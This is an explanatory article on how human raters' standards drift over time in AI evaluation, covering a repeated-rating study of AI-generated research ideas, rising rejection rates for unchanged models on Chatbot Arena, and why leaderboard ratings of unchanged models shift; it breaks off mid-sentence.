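Changes in method can overturn a result within months. In March 2018, Microsoft researchers reported that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional human translators, based on bilingual crowd workers' ratings of separate sentences. Two groups had new raters judge the same translations within the year. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk, 2018) reports that professional translators who saw whole documents preferred the human versions. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Antonio Toral and colleagues, 2018) reports that, with sentences shown in context, there was no parity once only text first written in Chinese was counted. The raters, the amount of context and the choice of text had all changed, while standards had had only months to change. If the two rounds had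 been ten years apart, the same reversal could easily have been mistaken for a rise in standards.

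## Scientists who rated the same research idea twice

A new group of raters may score old outputs lower because it is stricter than the original group. Asking the same people again removes that explanation. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two surveys, a median of a little over three weeks apart. Each survey contained six ideas from an AI system and one human-written idea, which was the same both times and served as the anchor. Between the surveys, the team used the first ratings to tune how the system selected its ideas.

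Zhang and colleagues concluded that scientists' standards drift and that the apparent improvement in the AI ideas disappeared after they corrected for this drift, but their data are too noisy to establish either claim.

### How the two surveys worked

The participants were researchers from six departments, ranging from biomedical engineering to sociology, and the ideas were tailored to each person's field. The human-written idea came from a recent paper by other people that was close to the participant's own work. For the AI ideas, OpenAI's GPT-4o combined a recent paper by the participant, or by the adviser of a junior participant, with a highly cited paper from the same or another department. It produced 100 candidates per person. All the ideas followed one template, with headings such as "Problem" and "Key Insight", so the format didn't reveal which one a human had written. Participants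 weren't told that they would see an idea again.

They gave each idea an overall quality score from 0 to 10 and rated it on eight dimensions, using three- or four-point scales:

- originality
- paradigm relatedness, or how far the idea departs from usual methods
- social and legal acceptability
- how easy it would be to implement
- whether it applies to the stated problem
- whether it would solve that problem
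- implicational explicitness, or how clearly it links the proposed action to the expected result
- clarity of wording

Each of the 63 people gave seven ideas nine scores each in both surveys, for a total of 7,938 ratings. All the ratings are absolute rather than comparative, so a change in how strictly people rated would affect them directly.

A language model acting as an evaluator chose which six of the 100 candidates each person saw. For the first survey, it used weights the team had set by hand. The team then adjusted the evaluator's scores and weights to match faculty members' ratings from that survey, and the evaluator chose six ideas from the same 100 again. On average, 2.78 of the six AI ideas appeared in both surveys. Tuning raised the evaluator's correlation with human scores from 0.19 to 0.32, which is still weak, so there was little reason to expect a large jump in quality.

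### Inconsistency and drift

The overall score of the repeated human-written idea rose by 0.44 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01. If standards hadn't changed, a shift at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in eight.

People who rate the same thing twice often give different scores even when their standards haven't changed. This *test–retest noise* raises some scores and lowers others, and it averages out over many raters. Drift in standards shifts scores in one direction, so adding raters doesn't remove it.

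The Duke researchers were quite inconsistent. Their scores for the repeated idea had an intraclass correlation of 0.586, which means that about 59% of the variation in scores persisted from one survey to the next. The typical error in a single score, called the standard error of measurement, was 1.585 points. A difference between two scores contains this error twice, so the smallest change in one person's score that would stand out from the noise at the 95% level is

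$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 1.585 \approx 4.4$$

A researcher who gave an idea a 5 and three weeks later a 9 may not have changed their standards at all.

Agreement varied by dimension. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.63 for acceptability and 0.60 for originality but only about 0.29 for clarity and implicational explicitness. Ratings did not shift significantly between surveys on any of the eight dimensions.

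The team also tested whether any of five factors predicted the repeated idea's score: the order of ideas, the quality of the ideas shown before it, the time between surveys, the time of day and the participant's seniority. None did. After controlling for these factors and for participants' own ratings of the idea on the eight dimensions, the remaining difference between surveys was 0.14 points (p = 0.48).

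### A result that depends on three people

An earlier version of the paper reported a larger and clearer drift of 0.61 points (p = 0.005) among 57 people. The team had removed three of 60 participants whose scores for the repeated idea had changed by an unusually large amount. Removing careless raters is normal, but the team judged carelessness by the same change that the study was meant to measure. Excluding people this way narrows the spread of the changes, which makes any average shift look more certain, and it can also move the average.

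The current version keeps everyone and shows what happens under several rules for removing outliers:

| People removed | People left | Change in repeated idea | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63 | +0.44 | 0.121 |
| 1 | 62 | +0.31 | 0.226 |
| 3 | 60 | +0.48 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 59 | +0.41 | 0.064 |

These averages imply that one person raised the idea's score by nine points out of a possible ten. Leaving that person out reduces the drift by almost a third. The next two people removed had lowered their scores by about ten points between them, and leaving them out too makes the drift statistically significant. The estimate is positive under every rule, which is some evidence of an upward shift, but the result is fragile because removing three people changes whether it is significant. The finding that test–retest reliability is limited held up better. The intraclass correlation was between 0.59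 and 0.74 in all these versions, and Zhang and colleagues now call the limited reliability their primary finding.

### What the researchers valued

Besides possibly becoming more lenient, the researchers may have changed what they were looking for. To check, the team estimated how much each dimension contributed to the overall score in each survey. In the analysis of 57 people, effectiveness, clarity and originality contributed most. An idea one standard deviation higher on effectiveness scored about 0.58 points higher overall, other things equal. Acceptability and paradigm relatedness made no significant difference.

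None of the eight weights changed significantly between surveys. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that people's priorities stayed stable while their leniency changed, which this report would call a change in severity without a change in taste. The result fits that reading, but with so few people the test could easily have missed a moderate change in one or two weights. The study also can't show whether people were coming to like the way AI systems write, because the common template removed most differences in presentation.

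### Whether the AI ideas improved

The team corrected for drift one person at a time. Suppose a participant's average score for the AI ideas rose from 5.0 to 5.5, while their score for the human-written idea rose from 6 to 7. The AI ideas gained half a point, the anchor gained a full point, and the corrected change is −0.5. Averaging this over all participants gives the study's main test of improvement:

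| | Average change | Corrected change |
|---|---|---|
| All AI ideas | +0.29 | −0.16 |
| AI ideas that appeared in only one survey | +0.57 | +0.12 |

The corrected change for all AI ideas is close to zero, and it is far from statistically significant under every outlier rule. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that the gains disappeared.

But the 95% confidence interval around −0.16 runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes both zero and the full uncorrected gain of 0.29. The data are compatible with the tuned system having chosen worse ideas, or with its entire apparent gain having been real. It would be fairer to say that we can't tell whether the ideas improved than to say "the gains vanished".

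Most of this uncertainty comes from the anchor. Each person's change on the AI ideas is the difference between two averages of six scores, while their change on the anchor is the difference between two single scores. If the two changes are unrelated, the anchor contributes about 85% of the variance in the corrected result. Subtracting the anchor change removes a possible bias of uncertain size but adds a lot of noise.

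An idea that appears in both surveys can't have improved, so including it dilutes any benefit from tuning. The ideas that appeared in only one survey are a better test of the tuned selection, and their corrected change is +0.12. The uncertainty from the anchor alone is more than half a point either way, so this result neither establishes a gain nor supports the claim that there was none.

### The other ideas that came back

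The repeated AI ideas can also serve as anchors, because they stayed the same and the same people rated them twice. The published averages give a rough idea of how their scores changed. About 46% of the AI ideas in each survey were repeats and 54% were not. If $x$ is the average change in the repeats, then

$$0.54 \times 0.57 + 0.46 \times x \approx 0.29$$

which makes $x$ about −0.03. This assumes that people who saw more repeats didn't differ systematically in how their scores changed. If it is roughly right, the researchers scored the human-written idea higher the second time but scored the unchanged AI ideas about the same.

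Across all the unchanged ideas, human and AI, scores drifted by only about 0.1 points on average. In a supplementary check, 24 people rated all seven of their ideas again, and the scores rose by a similar amount, 0.13 on average, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.51.

The result therefore depends on the choice of anchor. The new AI ideas gain 0.12 points if we subtract the change in the human-written idea's rating, but nearly half a point if we subtract the average change in rating across all the unchanged ideas. The unchanged AI ideas may be better anchors than the human-written one, since they resemble the ideas being compared.

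The half-point estimate could still be too high. The evaluator had learned from the first survey's ratings, so it may have been more likely to drop ideas that had scored low by chance. Replacing those with ideas of the same true quality would look like an improvement. The evaluator followed the ratings only loosely, so this effect is probably small, but the published averages don't show how small.

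### Recognising an idea

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity may have affected the second score. A participant who read a difficult summary in March may find it easier to follow in April and like it more for that reason. Shuffling the ideas and not announcing the repeat make people less likely to match their first scores on purpose, but people can still recognise something they read three weeks earlier.

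Experience with rating can raise scores too, even when every item is new. O'Connor and Cheema (2018), in *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?*, found that judges on a television dance competition gave higher scores over 20 seasons, and that professors gave higher grades when they taught the same course again. Because the dancers and students might really have improved, O'Connor and Cheema also ran an experiment in which people rated short stories in random order over two weeks, and the ratings still rose. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Ratings Rise Over Time Because They Feel Easier to Make*, this happens because judging becomes easier with practice and people mistake that ease for quality.

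Subtracting the anchor's change corrects for drift caused by practice, but it can mislead when the cause is recognition. Suppose practice adds 0.4 points to every idea in the second survey. The AI ideas would appear to gain 0.4 points without being any better, and the subtraction would remove that false gain. But if recognition adds 0.4 points only to ideas people have seen before, and the new AI ideas really are 0.4 points better, the subtraction would erase their improvement.

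The near-zero change implied for the repeated AI ideas is evidence against a large effect of either kind, since people had seen those ideas before too. A direct test would show an idea to half the participants only in the first survey and to the other half only in the second. Nobody would see it twice, so any difference between the halves beyond chance would come from practice or changed standards. This test would need many more raters, because some people are stricter than others, and those differences no longer cancel when different people give the two scores. Recognition is less of a concern in school testing programmes, because their scorers return to old answers after years and have marked a great many others in between.

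### How many anchors would be enough

The reported spread makes it possible to work out how large a study would need to be. The standard deviation of a person's change on one anchor is √2 × 1.585, or about 2.24 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.4 points at the usual 5% significance level, the number of raters has to be about

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 2.24}{0.4}\right)^2 \approx 250$$

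The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. With 63 raters and one anchor each, the study had only about a 29% chance of detecting such a shift, so it would probably have missed a real one. Detecting a 0.4-point gain in the AI ideas after correction would take nearly 300 raters, because the noise in those ideas' scores adds to the noise in the anchor scores.

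Adding anchors is easier than adding raters. If the noise in each idea's score is independent, averaging over four anchors halves it, and about 63 raters would be enough. Each participant's survey would have needed three more repeated ideas. Zhang and colleagues say that they used only one repeated idea to keep response rates up, and that more would have reduced the noise.

Extra anchors help less if a person's scores all move together, for example because they were in a better mood on the second day. Rating more anchors doesn't average out that shared change. If shared changes made up half the variance in the score changes, 63 raters would have only about an even chance of detecting a 0.4-point shift, however many anchors they rated.

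The check with 24 people suggests that this shared movement was small. Each person rated seven ideas twice, so independent noise alone should give their average changes a standard deviation of about 0.85 points. The reported interval implies about 0.89, if it treats each person's average as one observation. These 24 people's ratings measured the drift to within about 0.4 points, compared with nearly 0.6 for the 63 people who repeated only one idea. With the same noise as in the 24-person check, about 40 people repeating seven ideas each would have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.4-point shift.

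These numbers apply to expert ratings of research ideas, which are abstract and hard to judge. Raters may be more consistent about a simple factual answer, and a study would then need fewer raters. Zhang and colleagues also note that their participants came from one university and that two surveys can't show whether standards keep changing, settle or reverse. Extending the study to a year or more would answer that better than adding anchors, but the same people would have to keep returning. A large public platform can track its voters' standards for longer, with many more judgments of unchanged models, though different people may vote each month.

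## Unchanged models judged for fifteen months on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is better suited than two surveys a few weeks apart to measuring how standards change over a year, because the public kept voting on some models for months while those models stayed the same. Chen and colleagues used votes from May 2023 to August 2024 to test whether people became harsher towards the same models. Within a given pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month.

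The rise is hard to dispute, but it is less certain how much of it comes from rising standards. The study doesn't test whether voters' taste for style changed.

### Finding models that had not changed

LMSYS, the research organisation that ran the site at the time, published a log of the votes so that others could reproduce its leaderboard. Each record lists the two models, the vote, the time, a coded identifier for the voter, the language of the prompt, and the length of the prompt and of both answers, but not their text. A language model later labelled every prompt for seven features, including complexity, creativity and the need for specialist knowledge. Because one model applied the same criteria to all the prompts, a label means the same thing in 2023 as in 2024.

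Chen and colleagues sorted the 129 models in the log into three groups:

- 33 dated versions that companies offer as unchanging, such as gpt-4-0314
- 73 open-weight models, such as llama-2-70b-chat, whose developers had published the finished model for anyone to run
- 23 names that could refer to a changing model, such as gemini-pro

They dropped the last group and treated the other 106 models as frozen. Voters compared one frozen model with another 1,260,967 times, in 2,231 different pairs. These comparisons make up 70% of the votes in the period. All of them were blind, because the site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

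### Comparing each pair with itself

The mix of models on the site kept changing, which can hide a change in the voters. Suppose that in May half the votes go to a weak pair of models with a rejection rate of 30%, and half to a strong pair with a rate of 10%, so the overall rate is 20%. By July voters have become harsher on both pairs, and the rates have risen to 33% and 13%. But four votes in five now go to the strong pair, so the overall rate has fallen to 17%.

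To avoid this problem, Chen and colleagues fitted a regression with a *fixed effect* for each pair, which is a separate baseline for that pair:

$$\text{BothBad}_{ipt} = \alpha_p + \beta\,\text{Months}_t + \gamma' x_i + \varepsilon_{ipt}$$

The left side is 1 if vote $i$ on pair $p$ at time $t$ is "both are bad" and 0 otherwise. The baseline $\alpha_p$ accounts for how good the two models are, and $\beta$ is the remaining monthly rise in the rejection rate. Some versions of the regression also include $x_i$, which describes the prompt. The error term $\varepsilon_{ipt}$ is the variation the other terms don't explain. In the example, the baselines are 30% and 10%, and $\beta$ is 1.5 percentage points a month.

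The main estimate of $\beta$ is 1.71 points, with a standard error of 0.18 and a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4 to 2.1. The average rejection rate is 17.1%. The standard error allows for events that affect all votes in the same week, such as a news story that brings in unusual visitors. These events matter, because the standard error would be only 0.07 without that allowance.

### How fast rejections rose

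Few pairs stayed on the site for all fifteen months. People cast 92% of these votes in 2024, and half of the votes were on pairs shown for about two months or less. The long-term trend therefore comes from linking many short, overlapping comparisons. This trend is 1.91 points a month in the 2024 votes alone, 1.54 for pairs with at least three months of votes, and 1.10 for the few pairs with at least six months.

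Chen and colleagues also estimated the level for each month separately, without assuming a straight line. Rejections of the same pairs were 6.5 points above their May 2023 level by December 2023 and 17.8 points above it by August 2024. That is an average rise of about 1.2 points a month over the fifteen months, or 14 a year. Their reported annual rate of about 21 points comes from the straight-line estimate, which depends heavily on 2024. The lower figure seems the safer guide to the whole period.

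A simpler check compares the same pairs of models in two periods, without a regression. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024, and the rejection rate rose for every pair. The average, weighted by number of votes, rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The later votes came about 5.3 months after the earlier ones on average, so the rate rose by about 1.5 points a month. The pairs include some of the strongest models of 2023, such as gpt-4-0613 against claude-2.0, as well as small open-weight models. The fourteen results aren't independent of each other, though, because anything that affected the whole site would have affected all of them.

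A developer who looked only at the rejection rate across all models on the site, including the new ones, would have seen little change, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. Yet the models had become much better. Their average rating rose by 245 points, and a typical model from the last month would be expected to score about 78% against a typical model from the first. Without this improvement, the site-wide rejection rate would have reached about 37% if voters had become as much harsher on every pair as they did on the frozen ones.

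### Choosing the better answer

The extra rejections replaced votes for one answer or the other. The share of those votes fell by 1.62 points a month, while the share of ties stayed level.

When voters did choose, they picked the stronger model's answer about two-thirds of the time. "Stronger" means a higher Bradley–Terry rating over the whole period, and the analysis leaves out pairs rated less than 20 points apart. The stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024 (0.00 percentage points a month, standard error 0.13). Over the 7.4 months of 2024 in the data, that share could have moved by up to about two points in either direction, while rejections rose by about 14 points.

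The relative verdict held steady in 2024 but not over the full fifteen months. During the first months of the data, the stronger model's share fell, reaching a low 9.4 points below its May 2023 level. It then partly recovered, and from December onwards it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below that level. A straight line through the whole period has a slope of +0.13 and doesn't show these changes. Chen and colleagues point out that the early votes were few and covered a small set of models. That makes the fall less reliable, but it doesn't explain it. Voters may have grown less careful or changed what they liked, or some of the stronger models may have got worse.

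The votes from 2024 contradict the claim in *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?*, an article in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, that voters had stopped telling better answers from worse ones. If people had lost that ability, the stronger model's share of the votes would have drifted towards 50%.

But even the flat line in 2024 could have more than one explanation, because the set of votes behind it shrank. Suppose that out of 100 votes, 70 are choices, and the stronger model wins 47 of them, or 67%. Then 14 of the choices turn into rejections. If those 14 were close calls that would have split evenly, the stronger model keeps 40 wins out of 56, and its share rises to 71%. The actual share didn't rise, so either the choices that disappeared were much like the others, or voters became slightly worse at picking the stronger model and the two effects cancelled out.

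### A change in taste could hide in the average

The flat line is also weak evidence that voters' taste for style stayed the same. Suppose two pairs of models get equal numbers of votes, and the stronger model in each pair wins 67% of them. In one pair the stronger model writes the longer answers, and in the other it writes the shorter ones. If voters come to like long answers more, the stronger model's share might rise to 72% in the first pair and fall to 62% in the second. The average would still be 67%, even though taste had changed.

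Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a pooled share can hide offsetting changes in individual pairs. In a comparison of old and new models, these changes might not offset each other.

The log could have supported a direct test, since it gives the length of both answers. Chen and colleagues used length to check whether companies had changed how they ran their models, and as a control in one version of the regression. Neither the main analysis nor the appendices test whether the preference for longer answers changed from month to month. One way to do it would be to take only the votes for one answer or the other and fit

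$$\text{FirstWins}_{ipt} = \alpha_p + \beta\,\text{Months}_t + \delta L_i + \theta\,(L_i \times \text{Months}_t) + \varepsilon_{ipt}$$

where $L_i$ is how much longer the first model's answer is. A positive $\delta$ would mean that longer answers tend to win, which could simply be because they contain more. A positive $\theta$ would mean that length counts for more as time goes on, as it would if taste were moving that way. The log has no text, so a test like this couldn't cover headings, lists or tone.

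*A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, from the site's later operator, LMArena, covers votes from 17 April to 25 July 2025 and describes the weights that voters gave to style features as fairly stable. It shows this in a chart without giving figures, and a change too slow to notice in fourteen weeks could still add up over two years.

### Questions, servers and the website

With the pair of models fixed, rejections can rise because the voters have changed, because they ask different questions, because a company runs the same model differently, or because the website has changed. Chen and colleagues tested the last three by repeating the regression on different subsets of votes and with different controls. The rise was positive in all 28 versions they list and statistically significant in all but one. The table shows some of them:

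| Votes or controls | Rise in "both are bad" (points a month) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| Controlling for prompt language and content | 1.63 | 0.15 |
| Easy, one-question English prompts | 1.30 | 0.17 |
| Prompts that recur often | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Open-weight models | 2.12 | 0.29 |
| Models with stable answer length | 1.16 | 0.16 |
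| Within periods between major website changes | 2.61 | 0.48 |
| Within periods between any website changes | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| Final week left out | 1.56 | 0.17 |

Users of the site ask their own questions, which Chiang and colleagues say was a deliberate choice so that the prompts would reflect real use. The questions may therefore have become harder over the fifteen months.

The controls only partly address this. A prompt either has the "complexity" label or doesn't, so two prompts with identical labels can differ greatly in difficulty. Together, the recorded prompt features explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair. Chen and colleagues estimate that unrecorded features would have to be 36 times as strongly related to the trend as the recorded ones to explain it away. But the factor of 36 holds only if even a perfect description of the prompts would explain just 2.6%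 of the variation. If it could explain 10%, a factor of 2.7 would be enough, and unrecorded features as strong as the recorded ones would reduce the trend from 1.57 points a month to 0.98.

The result for easy English prompts is more convincing because those questions have less room to become harder. The rise among them is about a quarter smaller than in the full data, so harder questions may explain part of the trend, but most of it remains.

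In 2025 LMArena reported a substantial increase in hard prompts, which suggests that the questions change. But some of that increase may come from LMArena's switch to a different language model for labelling prompts. The published error rates imply that the new model would label about 20% more prompts as hard even if the prompts were the same.

New server settings for a frozen model often affect how much it writes, so Chen and colleagues tracked the answer length of 40 frozen models. Only eight passed their test for stability. Answers from gpt-4-0613 grew 0.1% longer a month, while those from llama-3-70b-instruct grew 5.9% longer and those from claude-3-opus became 3.2% shorter. New kinds of questions may explain part of this, but the results show that a frozen model's behaviour can change.

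For pairs of length-stable models, rejections rose by 1.16 points a month, about a third less than in the full data. These pairs also come from different months, so the difference doesn't cleanly measure how much changes in serving contributed. Length can't reveal every fault either, because a server bug could make answers worse without making them shorter. But to explain the whole rise, such faults would have had to affect models from many companies at once and keep getting worse for over a year.

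Programmers changed the code of the voting page 56 times, including eleven large changes. Rejections kept rising between the changes. If a new layout had made the "both are bad" button easier to notice, rejections should have jumped at that point and then stayed level. At the large changes, they rose or fell by 1.6 points on average, the same as at 36 dates the team chose for comparison. These tests use the dates when the code changed, which may differ from the dates when visitors saw the new page.

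Rejections did jump at other times, by 5.0 points when GPT-4o arrived in May 2024 and by 8.7 points on 7 August, when daily votes went from about 5,800 to 7,500. The August jump seems more likely to come from an influx of different visitors or a change in what people asked than from people gradually getting used to better AI, which wouldn't raise rejections that much in a day. The monthly figures climbed by about 11 points from December 2023 to August 2024, so sudden jumps may account for a fair part of the rise. But rejections also climbed in months without a jump, and the size of each jump is uncertain because each estimate uses only a few weeks of votes.

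### Whether the same people became harsher

Rejections would rise without anyone changing their mind if later voters were more sceptical than early ones. Chen and colleagues therefore compared each voter's earlier and later votes. Among voter identifiers that appear over at least a month, rejections of the same pairs rose by 1.90 points a month. These 24,508 identifiers make up only 6% of the total but account for 29% of the votes.

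A closer comparison uses only identifiers with two or more votes on the same pair of models, cast over a month apart. The rise in these votes was 2.30 points a month, but with only 11,642 votes the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1.0 to 3.6.

These results do not settle the matter, because an identifier does not always represent one person. Chen and colleagues explain that it comes from the device's network address. A university or office may share one address among many people, and a home connection can get a new one. If votes keep coming from an address for months, it may be more likely than most to belong to a group, and new members of that group may be stricter than the old ones. Some turnover could therefore remain even in the comparison meant to remove it. However, dropping the most active 1% of identifiers, which should include many of the busiest shared addresses, only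 lowers the rise from 1.90 to 1.83.

Newcomers were also harsher the later they arrived. When only the first vote from each identifier is counted, rejections of the same pairs rose by 1.25 points for each month of later arrival. A first vote in August 2024 was 11.6 points more likely to be a rejection than one in May 2023. These people had no earlier votes on record, so practice on the site can't easily explain their harshness. They may have become used to better AI elsewhere, or the people who arrived later may have been more demanding to begin with.

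More experienced voters also judged more harshly. Within the same month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.6 points more likely than other voters to reject both answers. O'Connor and Cheema found the opposite in their story-rating experiment, where ratings rose with practice. But its participants rated a set series of stories, whereas Arena's voters choose whether to return, and those who return often may have been stricter from the start.

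### Getting used to better AI

Chen and colleagues explain the rise with Helson's adaptation-level theory. In their account, someone who found an answer from gpt-4-0613 impressive in 2023 may find the same answer disappointing after a year of using newer models. The psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell called a related idea the "hedonic treadmill". People's expectations rise as their lives improve, so they end up about as satisfied as before. The site-wide figures are similar, as much better models received about as many rejections.

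The theory also fits the harsher first votes, since newcomers could have encountered better AI before visiting the site. If the theory is right, opinions of unchanged products should fall fastest in markets where quality improves fastest, which researchers could check using other kinds of ratings.

Voters might instead be reacting to what they have just seen. Someone who has read an excellent answer may reject two ordinary ones a minute later, and this would happen more often as the site added better models. The site chooses the models for each vote, so this is easy to test. Chen and colleagues found no such effect. For each 100 points added to the rating of the better model in the previous comparison, rejections changed by −0.11 points, with a standard error of 0.09. When they compared each voter's verdicts with that voter's other verdicts, the verdicts were slightly milder after a comparison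 that included a strong model.

That result rules out a sizeable short-term contrast effect, but it isn't direct evidence for slow adaptation. Nobody recorded which other AI systems the voters had used. The average quality of Arena's models also rose almost linearly over time, with a correlation of 0.99 between quality and date. Anything else that grew steadily over the same months, such as the difficulty of people's questions or public criticism of AI, would therefore fit the data equally well.

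The votes also can't distinguish a higher threshold from closer scrutiny. Chen and colleagues suggest using answers with known flaws to tell them apart. If voters in 2026 rejected more answers with a planted error but no more of the plain, flawless ones, they would be checking more closely. If they also rejected more of the flawless ones, their threshold would have gone up. The team also recommends asking voters at every comparison which answer is better and, separately, whether each one is acceptable. Voters who found both unacceptable would then still have to choose between them, so fewer choices would be lost to rejections.

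### Correcting one model with the others

A company that followed one of its unchanged models on Arena would probably have concluded that the model was getting worse. Of 18 unchanged models with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months, 17 had a significant rise in rejections. The average rise was 1.40 points a month.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the other models could reveal how much of this was common to all of them. For each of the 18, they:

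1. set aside every pair that included the model
2. used the remaining frozen pairs to estimate how much rejections had risen by each month
3. subtracted those monthly rises from the votes on the model's own pairs
4. estimated the trend that was left

This is the drift correction used for the school tests, with frozen models in place of old exam answers. It leaves out the model's own pairs because including them would put some of the change under test into the correction. The correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month, so about 86% of the rise was common to the other pairs. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

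The correction would remove a common rise caused by harder questions or a new website as well as one caused by stricter voters, provided that all pairs were affected alike. It is therefore useful for judging whether one model has got worse, but it is weak evidence that people's standards rose. It also can't remove a change in taste that helps some models and hurts others. Such a change might explain the trends left over in four models, or companies might have changed how they ran those models.

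A platform may sometimes want the uncorrected rejection rate. If people need more from AI than they did in 2023, a rise in that rate correctly shows that an old model serves them less well. Chen and colleagues advise publishing both the corrected and uncorrected rates, so that readers can see whether a model has changed and whether people still find it good enough.

### Newer votes, and old answers that people could judge again

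The study's data end in August 2024, and no independent replication seems to have appeared. The rise can't continue at 1.71 points a month indefinitely, because voters would be rejecting every answer from the fourteen long-running pairs within about four years. But nobody knows whether it has slowed, stopped or reversed.

LMArena's 2025 release contains the full text of about 140,000 conversations and includes "both are bad" votes. It covers only fourteen weeks, which is short for measuring a trend, and the site changed its interface partway through. After voting, people can now continue the conversation with two new models, which receive earlier answers as context. About 30% of votes come from these later rounds. If someone has just rejected both answers, each new model receives one of them, which could affect the next verdict. LMArena's analysis does not include a trend for rejections.

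These newer votes also share the main weakness of the old ones, which is that comparing votes from different months means comparing answers to different questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, which describes the same release, reports that prompts are almost never reused across pairs of models.

The text does allow a stricter test, however. Researchers could save a random sample of these prompts with both answers and have outside raters judge them once now and once in two years. With about 1,000 independent judgments in each round, the researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 17% to 22%. The original votes would make a poor first round, because Arena users judge answers to their own questions, and an outsider may not know what the user wanted.

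## Why an unchanged model's leaderboard rating can move

An unchanged model's rating on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, can move for reasons unrelated to voters' standards. In late 2023 the site rated Vicuna-33B, an early open-weight model, at 1093. The sample output in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement of the site's current rating software, rates o3, one of OpenAI's strongest models of 2025, at 1079. The two numbers are on different scales, so the lower one doesn't mean o3 is the weaker model.

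### Where the scale starts

Chiang and colleagues set one model's strength to zero to give the Bradley–Terry scale a fixed point. The public leaderboard's rating code, which Hugging Face hosts a copy of, shifts all the ratings so that llama-13b, a weak early model, gets exactly 800. On more recent leaderboards, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct has a rating of exactly 1114 with a margin of error of zero, so it has probably replaced llama-13b as the fixed point.

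A *reference model* can't serve as an anchor for detecting drift, because its rating is fixed. If voters come to like llama-13b's answers less, its rating stays at 800 and every other model's rating rises.

Without a reference model, a model's rating depends on which other models are included. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) reprints a version of the code that has no reference model, and its ratings average 1000. If ten models average 1000 and two new ones arrive that are 300 points above that average, all twelve ratings have to drop by 50 points to restore it, even if the older models have lost no votes.

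### Old models paying for new ones

Until late 2023 Arena used *online Elo*, the updating rule from chess. Every model started with 1000 points and gained or lost some after each vote:

$$R_A \leftarrow R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

$S_A$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and $E_A$ is the result that the current ratings predict. The site's code set $K$ to 4, so a win between equally rated models moved two points from the loser to the winner. One model gains what the other loses, so the average rating stays at 1000.

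Five open-weight models show what this did to early ratings. The first column comes from the site's first leaderboard, which Chiang and colleagues published, and the second from LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023):

| Model | 1 May 2023 | 22 June 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala-13B | 1082 | 992 | −90 |
| OpenAssistant-Pythia-12B | 1065 | 924 | −141 |
| Alpaca-13B | 1008 | 930 | −78 |
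| ChatGLM-6B | 985 | 905 | −80 |
| FastChat-T5-3B | 951 | 897 | −54 |

The older models lost 89 points on average in about seven weeks. During that time, the site added much stronger models, including GPT-4, which took points from the older ones. Most of the shared drop therefore came from the change in the pool of models. Harsher voting is a poor explanation, because a "both are bad" vote only moves points from the higher-rated model to the lower-rated one.

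The pool's average can't explain why some models lost more than others. OpenAssistant-Pythia lost 52 points more than the five models lost on average. That could be luck in the first weeks of voting, or the new opponents may have suited it badly, or voters' preferences may have changed. The published ratings aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

### The switch to Bradley–Terry

Online Elo gives recent votes more influence, and bryanyzhu shows that processing the same votes in reverse order changes the ratings substantially. The site first dealt with this by averaging the ratings over 1,000 shuffled orders. In late 2023 it began fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once. Chiang and colleagues found that the two methods gave very similar average ratings, so the switch itself shouldn't have changed an old model's rating much.

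Switching from online scores to scores fitted to all the votes together changed how ratings respond to drift. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil explain in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that an online score adapts when the pattern of votes changes, while a fitted score does not. Under the new method, the date of a vote makes no difference. If voters' tastes change, the rating of a model still on the site moves slowly as new votes accumulate, while a retired model's rating is still based on the votes cast when it was active.

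Small technical choices matter much less. In *Diference in Elo between HF Leaderboard and Colab Notebook*, a user, eduagarcia, asked why two official calculations from March 2024 disagreed, and a maintainer traced the difference to the solver's precision. Both calculations used the same 511,252 votes, and their ratings for the leading models differed by at most 0.44 points.

### A GPT-4 version that came back

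When the site adopted the new method, it also stopped combining votes for different versions of a model. The separate ratings were 1201 for gpt-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and 1152 for gpt-4-0613, the June version. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the older version should beat the newer one about 57% of the time.

The site had retired gpt-4-0314 at the end of June 2023, so the two ratings came mostly from different months. Chiang and colleagues offered three explanations:

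- the users or their prompts had changed around July
- the older version had never faced the models added after July
- people really did prefer the older version

To find out, they put gpt-4-0314 back on the site, including in direct comparisons with its successor. After about 1,000 new votes, they reported that its performance was "still robust". They published win rates but no separate rating for the new votes. Still, that many votes should determine a rating to within roughly 20 points, so a fall of 49 points would probably have been visible. This makes it more likely that voters really preferred the older version.

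Bringing the model back allowed a joint rating, which is a better test than comparing archived ratings. Until the model returned, its rating of 1201 fit all three explanations equally well.

### How severity leaks into a rating

Harsher voters can change Bradley–Terry ratings even if they choose between two answers exactly as before. The reason is the half win that each model gets from a vote without a winner. If $d$ is the share of votes that are decisive, meaning that they favour one answer, and $s$ is the stronger model's share of those, its average score is

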